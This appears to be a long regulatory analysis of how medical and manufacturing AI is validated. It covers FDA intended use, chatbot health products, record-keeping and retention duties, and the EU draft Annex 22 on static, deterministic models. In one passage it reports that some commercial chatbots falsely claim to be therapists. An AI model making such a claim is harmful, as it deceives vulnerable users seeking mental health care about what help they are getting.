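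They attribute the lack of FDA regulation to the disclaimers. The American definition of intent does not obviously support giving disclaimers so much weight, because it also covers a product's design and what the firm knows about its customers. The exception for off-label use wouldn't cover a chatbot that FDA has never reviewed and that patients use directly.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot devoted to health questions, and stated that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use covers diagnosis from symptoms and referral, that it is therefore an unregulated medical device, and that FDA should intervene. Their case is stronger than it would be against an ordinary chatbot, because OpenAI built and named this product for health. One objection is that people also bring their symptoms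 to search engines and medical encyclopaedias, and a rule based only on a maker's knowledge of such use would make those medical devices too. FDA has not regulated consumer chatbots, which MedTech Dive describes as outside the agency's current purview.

If FDA did ask for validation, testing the model by itself would not be enough. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* summarises an experiment in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with one of three chatbots and others with whatever they would normally use, such as a web search. Those with chatbots identified a relevant condition in about a third of cases and the right course of action in less than 44 percent, no better than those without. Yet the same models identified a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Much of the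 information was lost in the exchange between user and chatbot, the sort of failure that trials with intended users are meant to find.

Mental health raises the same problem on a larger scale. At a November 2025 meeting of FDA's digital health advisory committee on generative AI devices for mental health, experts worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, MedTech Dive reports. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for their mental health. A chatbot's claim to be a therapist is evidence of its intended use, whatever its terms of service say. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, notes that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices FDA had authorised was for mental health.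 However, FDA has a pilot programme that exempts some digital products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Has FDA authorised a device based on a language model?

Sources disagree on whether FDA has authorized a medical device that uses generative AI. In June, UpDoc (2026), a Californian company, announced clearance of the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". But after FDA published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had "not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device".

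FDA cleared UpDoc's app in December 2025 (FDA, 2025). Adults with type 2 diabetes talk or type to it about their blood glucose, meals and symptoms, and it tells them how much insulin to take under a plan their doctor has set. According to Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators and found it substantially equivalent to an older product in which patients enter their readings on a keypad. UpDoc submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and doctors could use the app safely, but no clinical trial. *FDA's 510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model.

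So both statements may be defensible. FDA cleared a dose calculator that includes a language model. The company could validate the product because it had given the model so little to do. A misheard glucose reading could still lead the algorithm to a wrong dose, but a tester can define that error in advance and count it.

Regulators have also accepted AI products with broader intended uses, provided that the makers specify what those uses are. In November 2026 a2z Radiology AI announced European certification of software that checks CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis for 182 findings. This intended use is very broad for medical software, but it is still a defined list, and a co-founder said that the company had evaluated each finding separately against criteria set in advance.

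### The argument that a general-purpose model has no intended use

A general-purpose model comes with no such list, and some conclude that nobody can validate one. The argument goes like this:

1. To validate software is to show that it suits its intended use.
2. An intended use can play this role only if it is specific enough to yield requirements that the software could fail.
3. The developer of a general-purpose model offers it for no specific use.
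4. Therefore nobody can validate a general-purpose model.

The conclusion is only that no amount of testing such models counts as validation in the regulatory sense. It does not imply that the models are unsafe or that testing them is pointless.

Developers invite users to ask about anything, so the uses they advertise, such as programming and research, exclude little. This weakens the objection to the third step that developers do advertise particular uses. FDA sees a similar difficulty even in products with a medical purpose. In its August discussion paper, it warns that open-ended inputs and variable outputs can make it harder to confine a product's intended use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). FDA also asks whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes an app's advice any less directive. The paper sets no policy, and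 Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that it drew hundreds of comments.

The most common reply is that the argument is right, but whoever builds a symptom checker or a dose calculator from the model should validate that application. On this view the model is a component like any other off-the-shelf software, and nobody validates an operating system for every possible use. FDA takes this view in its paper. It suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential files about their models, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any device use. The device's maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. In some settings regulators may not allow such applications at all. The EU's draft Annex 22, on AI in drug manufacturing, would exclude language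 models from critical uses.

UpDoc shows that this approach can work, but the approach leaves gaps. When someone asks a general-purpose chatbot a medical question, no second company has defined an application, so only the model's developer could validate anything. The harms that most worry lawmakers, such as help with biological weapons, aren't specific to any application either. A company that sells a writing aid has no reason to test for them and probably lacks the expertise. These gaps are one source of the dispute over whether to regulate models or their applications.

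Others reject the second step because society already licenses doctors to do very general work, without tying the licence to a list of 182 findings. The discussion paper raises the idea of a similar "competency-based" assessment, in which a device would first take standard benchmark tests and then have its competence confirmed with real or simulated patients. Weissman and colleagues had likewise suggested authorising "generalized" decision support, although they added that nobody knows the best way to assess it. The regulatory specialist Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that benchmarks and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz also objects that the discussion paper never explains how to write the requirements from which a maker would derive its pass marks. That was the original problem, and the comparison with doctors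 doesn't solve it. An examiner can infer a good deal about a doctor from a few hundred questions, because people who can answer them tend to have other abilities as well. It is far from clear that the same inference holds for a model that passes the exam.

A different approach is to test against named harms instead of named uses. The developer or a legislator lists outcomes that the model must not bring about, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, and testers try to produce them. This avoids the third step, because nobody has to know what the model is for. Ordinary device work has a precedent in the pump's requirement not to start an infusion above the limit, a prohibition that a tester can check without asking whether the treatment helps the patient. The Weissman experiment had the same form, with a forbidden kind of answer defined beforehand, fixed prompts and a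 count of the violations.

The pump's prohibition was easy to test, however, because it set a numerical limit of 10 milligrams an hour, whereas experts will disagree about what counts as "substantial help". Random tests also give weaker statistical evidence about a model, because they do not resemble a person who wants a pathogen and keeps rephrasing the request until something works. And a model could pass every test on the list but still give useless medical advice or cause a harm that nobody thought to include. Testing for named harms can support a claim that a model is unlikely to cause certain disasters under the conditions tested, but it cannot show that the model is fit for a particular purpose, as a device maker must show for its device.

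## Which test and study records must be kept, and for how long

The evidence for a device is often years old by the time anyone questions it. The engineers who ran the tests may have left, and the maker may have replaced the version they tested. Because AECL did not document its tests of the Therac-25 repairs, nobody outside the company could check whether the tests had happened or had covered the right things.

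The American device regulation takes many of its definitions from the vocabulary standard ISO 9000, which defines a record as a document that states results achieved or provides evidence of activities performed. A procedure sets out what staff should do in future. A maker should rewrite a procedure when it finds a better way of working, but it may change a record only to correct an error, and the original entry must remain visible.

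Device makers keep four kinds of records: the design and its tests, studies on people or in the laboratory, production and changes, and events in use. Different rules govern each kind, and inspectors learn something different from each.

### Design and test records

The dose-limit tests in the infusion pump example produce design and test records. Under ISO 13485, the design file must contain the requirements, the reviews, and the results and conclusions of verification and validation. The maker must also document its test methods and acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, explain its choice of sample size. An inspector can use this file to check whether the maker set the pass criteria before seeing the results, and whether the version that passed is the version on sale.

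FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which explains the new quality regulation and answers public comments on it, recommends that such evidence be quantitative, in proportion to the risk, but accepts that some makers will not be able to produce numbers. FDA disagreed with a commenter who wanted makers to choose between qualitative and quantitative data. For the pump, a good record would cover twenty repetitions of each case and give the weight of fluid on the scale each time, rather than just stating that "the limit worked". FDA also expects to see records during an inspection, or within a working day or two if the maker stores them elsewhere.

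The European Union's Medical Device Regulation calls the comparable file "technical documentation" and requires enough detail for an authority to assess whether the device complies. The file must include both favourable and unfavourable clinical data. Without that rule, a maker could leave out its unfavourable data, and an authority could not tell its file from that of a maker that had none.

### Records of studies on patients and in the laboratory

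When a company tests an unapproved device on patients, both the sponsor and the investigators must keep records. The sponsor, usually the maker, starts the study and supplies the devices, and an investigator is a doctor who runs it at a particular hospital. eCFR's *§ 812.140 Records* requires investigators to keep each patient's consent form and medical history, and to record the date and time of each use of the device, any harmful effects, and the date and reason for every departure from the study plan. Sponsors must keep their correspondence, their agreements with investigators, reports of harmful effects, and details of every shipment and return.

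These duties overlap, perhaps on purpose, so an inspector can check one party's records against the other's. If the sponsor's shipping records show forty devices sent to a hospital, and the doctor's records account for thirty-five, the inspector can ask about the other five. The inspector can also check whether the patients in the published results existed, consented and received the treatment, and whether the sponsor left any patients out.

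Studies on animals, tissue or cells come under a stricter rule, known in the industry as Part 58 for its place in the federal code. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) requires a laboratory to keep all raw data from a safety study. Raw data are the original worksheets, notes and instrument readings, or exact copies of them, that someone would need "for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report of that study." Technicians who write by hand must use ink and date and initial each entry. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible, give a reason, and sign and date the change. A quality assurance unit, independent of the staff who run the study, inspects the work and checks the final report against the raw data.

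The laboratory must also keep physical specimens, such as slides of tissue. A later pathologist who doubts the report can then examine the same slide instead of relying on the first pathologist's description. Laboratories need not keep blood or urine at all, and may discard other fragile specimens once they have deteriorated too far to evaluate. For software, the nearest equivalent would be a preserved copy of the exact version that the testers ran.

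Part 58 does not require anyone to preserve such a copy, however, because it does not cover software tests. It defines a "test system" as an animal, plant or microorganism, or a part of one. A company that runs pump software on prepared inputs is therefore not conducting a laboratory study under Part 58, even if its study of the pump's tubing in rabbits is one. The software test results belong in the design file, where the rules on original observations are looser.

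### Production, changes and events in use

Production records link a design to the individual devices that patients use. The current US regulation, as published in the eCFR, requires manufacturers to record the unique device identifier, a standard code, for each device or batch. Its definition of a batch allows for devices that share a software version. For software, production is mostly this kind of tracking, because copying a program correctly is easier than knowing which hospital runs which copy. ISO 13485 adds records of each design change and its review. With both sets of records, an inspector can establish which devices share a defect, where they went and when the defect entered the design.

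Makers of implants and of devices that support or sustain life must also record components that could cause the device to fail its safety requirements. Several commenters told FDA that this would be difficult for devices that use off-the-shelf technology, but FDA answered that it considers such records essential. If a maker does not know which of its products contain a purchased software library, it cannot tell which to repair when someone finds a bug in the library.

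Once a device is in use, its maker must record complaints about possible failures. For complaints that the maker investigates or must report, eCFR lists what the record must contain: the device and its identifier, the date the complaint arrived, who complained and about what, any correction, and any reply. A maker that decides not to investigate must record why. Servicing records must contain similar details, including any test data. These files show an inspector when the maker first heard of a problem and what it did next. A dated complaint file would have let an inspector check AECL's assurance to the Yakima hospital about injuries elsewhere.

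People write complaints after the event and record only what they noticed. An automatic device log could show what the software was doing in the seconds before an injury. Airliners must carry flight recorders for this reason, but the device quality regulation has no general requirement for a device to log its own operation. After the overdoses in Tyler, the hospital's physicist and the operator had to re-enter the treatment repeatedly until they reproduced "Malfunction 54". A time-stamped list of keystrokes would have given them the sequence.

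### Electronic records and audit trails

Nearly all of these records are now electronic, and a file is much easier to alter without trace than a page in ink. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, part of a rule the industry calls Part 11, covers systems where the people responsible for the records also control access to them. Those people must limit access to authorised staff, produce accurate copies for inspectors, and have written policies that hold staff accountable for what they sign electronically. They must also validate the record-keeping software, including its ability to detect altered records.

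The central control is the audit trail, a log that the computer generates automatically whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. Suppose an engineer opens the pump's test record on the evening before an inspection and changes the third result from "Started" to "Refused". The audit trail must record the date and time of the change, and the change must not obscure the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. Part 58 also requires the reason for any change to laboratory data to be recorded. This may be the most useful item for an inspector, since honest corrections usually have a short, ordinary explanation.

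An audit trail cannot show whether the first entry was true. If the tester had typed "Refused" while watching the pump start, the system would have preserved the false result. To detect that, an inspector would need separate evidence, such as the scale readings.

FDA also enforces Part 11 less strictly than it is written. In its 2003 guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, the agency acknowledged concerns that some readings of the rule would greatly increase costs and discourage new technology without much benefit to public health. It said it would use discretion in enforcing the requirements on validation, audit trails, retention and copying. Companies must still satisfy whichever other rule requires the record.

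A company must also be able to open its files throughout a long retention period. According to ECRIN's *Guideline on the content, management and archiving*, a summary of the EU's guideline on drug trial files, a sponsor can keep the original computer system running, emulate it on a newer one, or move the data to a new format. If it moves the data, it must validate the transfer to show that nothing was lost, and it must also preserve the audit trail.

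### What the records are for

Regulators want to be able to reconstruct a study, which means tracing a published result back to the observations behind it. This takes less work than repeating the study, since a reader only has to check each step someone else took. Part 58 includes reconstruction in its definition of raw data and requires a study's final report to state where the laboratory stores the data and specimens.

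A maker that finds a faulty part needs to know who has it, and raw data from the original study are of little use for that. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 21.51 Maintenance and inspection of records*, a supplier of basic components for nuclear plants must keep its evaluation of a defect for five years, but must keep the list of its customers for ten years after delivery. The longer period is presumably because a component may be in a plant for years before anyone discovers a defect.

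The American laboratory rules are strict because of fraud. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was one of the largest toxicology laboratories in the United States in the 1970s, and drug and chemical companies relied on its animal studies when they applied for government approval. In 1976 FDA investigators found that IBT's reports did not match its raw data. Technicians had marked many dead rats "TBD/TDA", which meant the bodies were too decomposed to examine. For many other studies the raw data were missing, so regulators could not tell which results were genuine, and companies had to repeat tests on products already in use. In 1983 a federal jury convicted three former IBT managers of fraud, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Keplinger* (1985).

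Discoveries at IBT and similar ones at other laboratories led FDA to write Part 58. Under it, FDA can refuse to consider a study if the laboratory does not allow an inspection. It can also disqualify a laboratory if violations damaged the validity of its studies and milder measures would not work. FDA may then re-examine every application that relied on the laboratory, including approved ones, and may presume that its studies are unacceptable until the applicant shows otherwise. Drug and device companies therefore have a strong reason to check a laboratory's record-keeping before hiring it. Any duty to submit the results to FDA remains even if they no longer count in the product's favour, so a company cannot use a laboratory's violations to withhold a bad result.

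Records also help settle who should pay for an injury. If a national authority in the European Union believes a device has caused damage, it must, on request, help the injured patient or the patient's insurer obtain the documents the maker would use to show compliance. It may refuse if the parties would ordinarily obtain them through a court case, and it must weigh data protection and trade secrets. Without this rule, a patient injured by software would have to argue about a design that only the maker has seen. Good records may also be the maker's best defence.

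### How long each record lasts

The table gives the minimum periods in law, or in a standard to which the law refers, with the event that starts each clock.

| Record | Minimum period | Event that starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| US device quality records | The device's lifetime as the maker defines it, and at least 2 years | The maker's release of the device |
| US device studies on people | 2 years | The end of the study, or the date when no marketing application needs the records, whichever is later |
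| US laboratory studies in a marketing application | 2 years or 5 years, whichever is shorter | FDA's approval (2 years) or submission of the results (5 years) |
| US laboratory studies that nobody submits | 2 years | The end of the study |
| EU device files | 10 years, or 15 for implants | The last device's arrival on the market |
| EU device studies on people | 10 years, or 15 for implants | The end of the study or, if the device later goes on sale, the last device's arrival on the market |
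| EU drug trials | 25 years | The end of the trial |
| US aircraft production quality records | 5 years, or 10 for critical components | None named |
| US aircraft repair records | 2 years | Approval of the repaired item for return to service |

The first entry comes from clause 4.2.5 of ISO 13485, which RapidFacto's *ISO 13485 Document Control Guide* summarises. Under the standard, the maker defines the device's lifetime. A pump's maker can base the figure on when the motor wears out. Software does not wear out, so its maker could justify almost any number, and the two-year minimum is the only firm part of the rule. FDA's previous regulation, as the Johner Institute quotes it, had a similar period based on the "design and expected life of the device".

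For device studies, the regulation is a safer guide than FDA's summary of it. FDA's web page *IDE Records* mentions only two kinds of application that can extend the retention period, while the regulation lists five, including the 510(k) notification, so a sponsor that relied on the page could destroy its records too early. MedDeviceGuide's *Medical Device Trial Master File TMF ISF ISO 14155 Guide* contrasts the two-year US retention period with the ten-year European one, which comes from an annex to the EU regulation.

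Oddly, the rule for American laboratory studies requires records to be kept for only the shortest of its listed periods. The Environmental Protection Agency's nearly identical rule for pesticide studies, *§ 160.195 Retention of records* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the longest. If the agency has approved the pesticide, the records must be kept for as long as the company holds the permit. An investigator who suspects a problem with a pesticide twenty years after its approval can therefore ask for the original data, whereas a laboratory may have lawfully discarded the data for a device by then.

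The longest fixed period in the table is the 25-year minimum in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), which governs drug trials. Patients' medical files follow national law instead. The regulation also requires any alteration to the archived file to be traceable. Britain has adopted the same general minimum of 25 years. According to the British government's *Archiving and retention of clinical trial records*, its new rules took full effect on 28 April 2026, but trials whose sponsors applied before that date keep a five-year minimum.

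In aviation, *§ 21.137 Quality system* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) requires manufacturers to keep quality records for five or ten years but doesn't say when the period starts, and the wording is the same in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). A manufacturer might count from the part's inspection, completion or delivery. The rule for repair shops, *§ 145.219 Recordkeeping* (eCFR), counts from the approval for return to service. Legislators who write retention periods for AI developers also have to choose a starting event, which can matter more than the number of years.

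### The clocks for one device

Suppose a company makes an implantable version of the painkiller pump that delivers the drug near the spine through a thin tube. A laboratory completes a long animal study of the tube on 30 June 2028, and a study in patients at American and German hospitals ends on 30 September 2029. The company submits both sets of results to FDA in an application for premarket approval on 15 January 2030, and FDA approves the pump on 15 January 2031. Sales begin in the United States and Europe on 1 March 2031. On 30 June 2038 the company releases the last pump, places it on the European market and withdraws the product from sale. It has defined the pump's lifetime as ten years from release.

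| Record | Clock starts | Duty ends |
|---|---|---|
| Animal study, US | 15 January 2031 | 15 January 2033 |
| Patient study, US | When the application no longer needs it | 15 January 2033 or 30 June 2040 |
| Quality records specific to the first pump, US | 1 March 2031 | 1 March 2041 |
| Quality records specific to the last pump, US | 30 June 2038 | 30 June 2048 |
| Patient study and technical documentation, EU | 30 June 2038 | 30 June 2053 |

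The retention period for the animal study ends first. The laboratory need only keep its records for five years from submission, which would end in January 2035, or two years from approval, which ends sooner. It may therefore discard its raw data and tissue slides more than five years before the maker sells the last pump. If tubes begin to break down inside patients in 2036, the maker should still have the study's conclusions in its design file, but the tissue may no longer be available to re-examine.

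The duty to keep records of the American patient study could end on either of two dates because the regulation does not define when evidence is no longer needed to support an approved application. It ends in January 2033 if the evidence is needed only until approval, or in June 2040 if the evidence is needed for as long as the pump is on sale. A cautious sponsor would choose the later date, and a sponsor that also ran the study in Germany must keep the records until 2053. In practice, a company that sells in several markets probably keeps its records for the longest period any of them requires.

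Even a retention period based on a device's lifetime can end while the device is still in use. If a hospital stores the last pump for a year before implanting it, the patient could still be relying on it in June 2049, a year after the US duty to keep its quality records has ended.

The dates change a great deal if the pump fails. Suppose the patient study goes badly, and the maker abandons the project in September 2029 without applying to sell the pump. American rules then require it to keep the patient study records until 30 September 2031 and the unsubmitted animal study records until 30 June 2030. In Europe, it must keep the patient study records until September 2044. The American rules thus let a company discard its evidence about a dangerous design soonest when the design never reached the market. That makes sense if the only purpose is to protect patients who have the device, but less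 sense if another company might try the same idea ten years later. The European drug rule avoids this problem by requiring companies to keep records for 25 years after the trial ends, whether or not the drug succeeds.

### Do record duties reward paperwork?

Many engineers and manufacturers complain that inspectors check documents because documents are easy to check, and that companies respond by producing them. A maker can have a complete design file for a pump that nurses routinely bypass. The file proves only that the maker ran certain tests, which may not have been the right ones.

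Part of this complaint is correct, and regulators have conceded it more than once. FDA's draft of the new quality regulation appeared to require a signature from everyone who approved any record. After manufacturers objected, FDA dropped the requirement and kept signatures only for the documents and records that ISO 13485 requires someone to approve. FDA also estimates that adopting ISO 13485 will save about $532 million a year after costs. Most of the savings go to firms that previously had to comply with both the American rule and the standard, which FDA considers substantially similar. If the estimate is roughly right, much of the old paperwork did not improve safety.

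The complaint is weaker against records needed after an accident. Signing a form twice doesn't make patients safer, but investigators need to know which version of the software a pump was running, what the tests found, and when the first complaint arrived. One comment to FDA suggested that the burden of keeping component records could make devices less available. The cost is a fair concern, especially for a small firm, but the maker can budget for it in advance. Without the records, a hospital may be unable to find out whether its pumps have a known defect, and must then either stop using them or take the risk.

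A subtler objection is that access to records changes what people write in them. Under the old regulation, inspectors did not see a maker's internal audits, its audits of suppliers or its management reviews. The new regulation removed that protection in February 2026, although commenters objected that the reports would become less complete or less useful. FDA replied that foreign regulators already had access to such reports, that makers keep them anyway, and that inspectors could already see much of the underlying data. These replies address the burden on makers, but not the worry that an auditor who expects an inspector to read the report will leave out the most embarrassing finding or mention it by phone instead.

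Under Part 58, by contrast, inspectors may copy almost everything in a laboratory's archive, but the laboratory need not show them the quality assurance unit's findings or the actions taken on them. FDA can see the dates of the unit's inspections and ask managers to certify that the inspections are carried out and followed up. The unit can therefore still write a frank report in private, whereas a device maker's auditor who sees nurses select "other drug" to get around the dose limit now has to describe the problem in a document that FDA may read.

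## Fixed and deterministic software, and how a validated product may change

The record of a validation study remains evidence about a product only if patients encounter the same software that the testers ran, the software responds to a given input as it did in the study, and people use it for the task the testers had in mind. Regulators often state these conditions in a single sentence, but they are separate, and many AI systems meet only one or two of them.

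### Three properties that can come apart

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model does well on examples. A model is fixed if its parameters do not change in use. Regulators also call such a model static, frozen or locked. Output is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. The infusion pump's dose limit is fixed and deterministic. It is also narrow, meaning that it has one stated task and a range of inputs that can be described.

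A language model can be fixed without being deterministic or narrow. At each step it calculates a probability for every word that could come next, and the program around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a factory worker asks whether the company may ship a batch with a cracked vial in it, and the model gives "no" a probability of 97 percent and "yes" 3 percent. If workers ask a hundred times in the same words, they will get about three wrong answers, although the model has not changed. Testers can deal with this by repeating the question. By the formula for a clean run of tests, 300 correct answers in a row would support a claim that this wording produces a wrong answer at most about 1 percent of the time.

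The developer can make the same model deterministic by always taking the most probable word, or by reusing the same random numbers on every run. In practice this also takes some control over the hardware. If the model always takes the most probable word, it always answers "no" to the worker's question, and a single run is enough to establish that. But if a second worker phrases the question differently, the probabilities may shift to 45 percent for "no" and 55 percent for "yes". The deterministic model then gives the wrong answer every time, whereas the sampling model would be right 45 percent of the time. Determinism helps investigators reproduce a failure, but it doesn't make failures rarer, and testing one wording shows little about how the model will answer another.

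Suppose a camera system inspects tablets on a conveyor, accepts or rejects each one, and adjusts its parameters whenever an operator overrules it. Its task is very narrow, and its output is deterministic between adjustments. On Monday, it rejects a tablet with a small chip. During the week, hurried operators overrule it to accept dozens of chipped tablets, and by Friday it accepts the same photograph it rejected on Monday. Monday's test results no longer apply to the software in use. If a second factory uses the system, its copy has probably changed in a different way.

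| System | Fixed parameters | Deterministic output | Narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model that samples its words | Yes | No | No |
| Same model, always taking the likeliest word | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tablet inspector that keeps learning | No | Only between updates | Yes |
| Tablet inspector, frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A maker can deal with sampling through repeated runs, and with learning by freezing the model or retesting it after every update. None of these helps with breadth. For that, the maker has to restrict the task, for example by having a language model only sort reports of factory incidents into high, medium and low risk. Breadth is therefore a property of the product, since the same frozen model can be used in a broad product or a narrow one.

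### Draft Annex 22

In July 2025, European medicines regulators published a draft rule that makes two of these properties a condition of use. The draft, *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which govern how companies make medicines. According to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S, while the FDA and its British counterpart observed.

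The draft covers machine-learning models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models should be static and deterministic, and the draft concludes that generative AI, including language models, should not be used in critical applications. Companies may use it for other work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

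The draft excludes language models by name, but this doesn't quite follow from its two conditions. A company could freeze a language model and fix its random numbers, and the model would then meet both conditions as the draft defines them. The draft's next requirement is a better reason for the exclusion, because many language model products could not meet it.

Before anyone tests a model, an expert in the manufacturing process must approve a detailed description of its task and of the data it will receive, including "all common and rare variations". The draft calls this range of data the input sample space. For a frozen version of the tablet inspector, the description would cover chips, cracks, stains, dust on the lens and two tablets touching, and it would divide the images into subgroups by characteristics such as type of defect and production line. ISPE (2025), a professional society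 for pharmaceutical engineers, worried in its comments that regulatory inspectors might take the phrase "full sample space" to require a test of every possible input. A sensible inspector would probably accept tests of every kind of tablet defect, but it is hard even to identify the kinds of input for a chat window that accepts any text.

The expert also sets the acceptance criteria before testing, and they must be at least as demanding as the performance of the process that the model replaces. If human inspectors catch 96 percent of cracked tablets, the camera must catch at least 96 percent too. The draft also requires each subgroup to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence, which can take many samples. If the camera catches all 40 cracked tablets in a test set, that supports, at 95 percent confidence, a miss rate of no more than about 7 percent, but the factory needs no more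 than 4 percent. Showing that would take about 75 cracked tablets without a miss, or nearly 120 with one, and a similar number for every other defect with the same target. Drapeau suspects that the human inspectors' catch rate is harder to obtain than the camera's, because most organisations have never measured how often their people make mistakes.

Test data must be independent, meaning that nobody used them to develop or train the model. The factory can collect them after training ends, or set them aside beforehand where the developers have no access. A new photograph of a tablet used in training may not appear in the final test unless the relevant features are independent. The factory must also log which data the testers used, when, and how many times. The count matters because repeated testing raises the chance that an inadequate model passes by luck. If each of 20 inadequate versions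 has a 5 percent chance of passing by accident, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

Drapeau argues that no factory can prove this independence for a language model that a supplier trained on much of the web, since the factory can't inspect the training data. This is true of old test cases but overstated in general, because the draft allows testers to collect data after training. A factory incident from last month can't be in the training data of a model that the supplier froze last year. That data could include an older, nearly identical incident, though, so the test results might still slightly overstate the model's performance.

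After the test, the factory must keep the results, the test data and, where relevant, the physical objects, much as a toxicology laboratory keeps its tissue slides. Years later, an inspector can look at a tablet and check whether the expert labelled it correctly, and engineers can run a new version of the model on the old images. The drawback of reuse is that developers learn something about the test set each time they see the results. ISPE asked the drafters to remove much of the detail on retention, saying that practice is changing quickly and companies need flexibility. The data still seem worth keeping however practice changes, since nobody can recreate them from a summary.

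Two further requirements concern individual decisions. During testing, the system should record which features of an image led to a rejection, so that a reviewer can tell if the camera is reacting to a scratch on the conveyor. It should also log a confidence score where applicable, and the company should consider having the model mark very uncertain cases "undecided". Drapeau doubts that either works for language models. A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, which may not describe the calculation behind the answer. A high probability for a word also does not mean that the sentence is true.

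Once the model is in use, change control applies to the model, the computer system around it and the manufacturing process. If the factory installs a brighter lamp or gives the tablets a glossier coating, it must assess whether to retest the model, even though the model's parameters haven't changed, and must justify any decision not to. It must also be able to detect unauthorised changes. It must monitor for drift by regularly checking that the model still performs as it did and that its inputs still fall within the described space.

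Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a real case of inputs leaving that space. A consultant's client had built a tool that read reports of factory incidents and proposed a risk rating for the quality team to approve or reject. A periodic review compared the ratings by site and found that one site had no incidents rated high-risk. The client had trained the tool on reports from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. Without words such as "sterile" in the report, the tool rated everything low or medium, including some incidents that deserved a high rating. Each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at any new site.

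The case is also evidence against one concession in the draft, which lets a factory test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision and the factory monitors that person's performance as it would any other manual process. Here people made the final decision, and they missed a pattern that was obvious once someone compared a few months of ratings.

### Objections from industry

EMA (2026) told industry groups at a meeting in February that the consultation on the draft had closed in October 2025 and drawn about 1,300 comments. Companies there asked for permission to use generative AI in critical applications under "a robust risk-based framework". The regulators replied that they were still listening and had no position yet.

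ISPE had objected in more detail to limiting critical uses to static and deterministic models, and proposed that the annex set expectations for other models instead of excluding them. It suggested measures for generative output, such as whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It also complained that the draft sorts uses into critical and non-critical when risk comes in degrees, and does not define "direct impact". A cautious company might therefore treat nearly everything as critical.

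Industry has a good case on randomness. Drapeau points out that drug makers already validate biological tests whose results vary from run to run, by measuring the variation and setting limits for it. They could do the same for a model that samples its words. An investigator would lose the ability to replay a failure exactly, but a log of the inputs, outputs and random numbers would restore most of that ability.

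Even if the condition were dropped, language models would still be hard to use under the rest of the draft. A factory that reaches a supplier's model over the internet may not find out when the supplier changes the parameters or the hidden instructions, so it cannot tell when its own test results no longer apply. A contract that guarantees a fixed version and notice of changes would help, if the supplier agrees to one.

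Drapeau proposes that factories stop trying to validate the model alone and instead qualify a particular reviewer using a particular version of a system for a particular task, repeating the exercise when any of these changes. A factory could plant fabricated references and altered facts to test whether the reviewer catches them. This resembles a test in sterile manufacturing, where operators regularly run the whole filling process with a growth medium in place of the drug, and the room, equipment and people pass or fail together. Drapeau concedes that people tend to trust machines too readily, and that a reviewer sees a finished document with no reliable trace of how it was produced. In April 2026 FDA sent a warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

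*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) is a May 2026 interview with Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors. He said the drafters were considering whether to classify models by their impact on patients and product quality, and by how far a company can reduce the risks, instead of by whether the output is deterministic.

They sought evidence at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. According to EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, outside experts presented on the first day and the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private on the second. EMA asked how guardrails, such as filters on a model's output, could stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some critical decisions are beyond any combination of guardrails and human oversight. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists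 speakers from trade or professional associations for all six topics, including ISPE on validation. The associations' members know the factories best, but many also want the restriction relaxed, and the drafters will presumably take that into account.

EMA expects the workshop to produce a report. In February it hoped to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data group, put publication in early 2027. As of early November 2026, the annex was still a draft and still excluded language models.

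### Learned and learning systems in aviation

Aviation regulators have focused on whether a model's parameters are fixed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes learned AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in operation, and treats the two as different problems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that the developer has frozen by the time of approval, but not those that learn in service.

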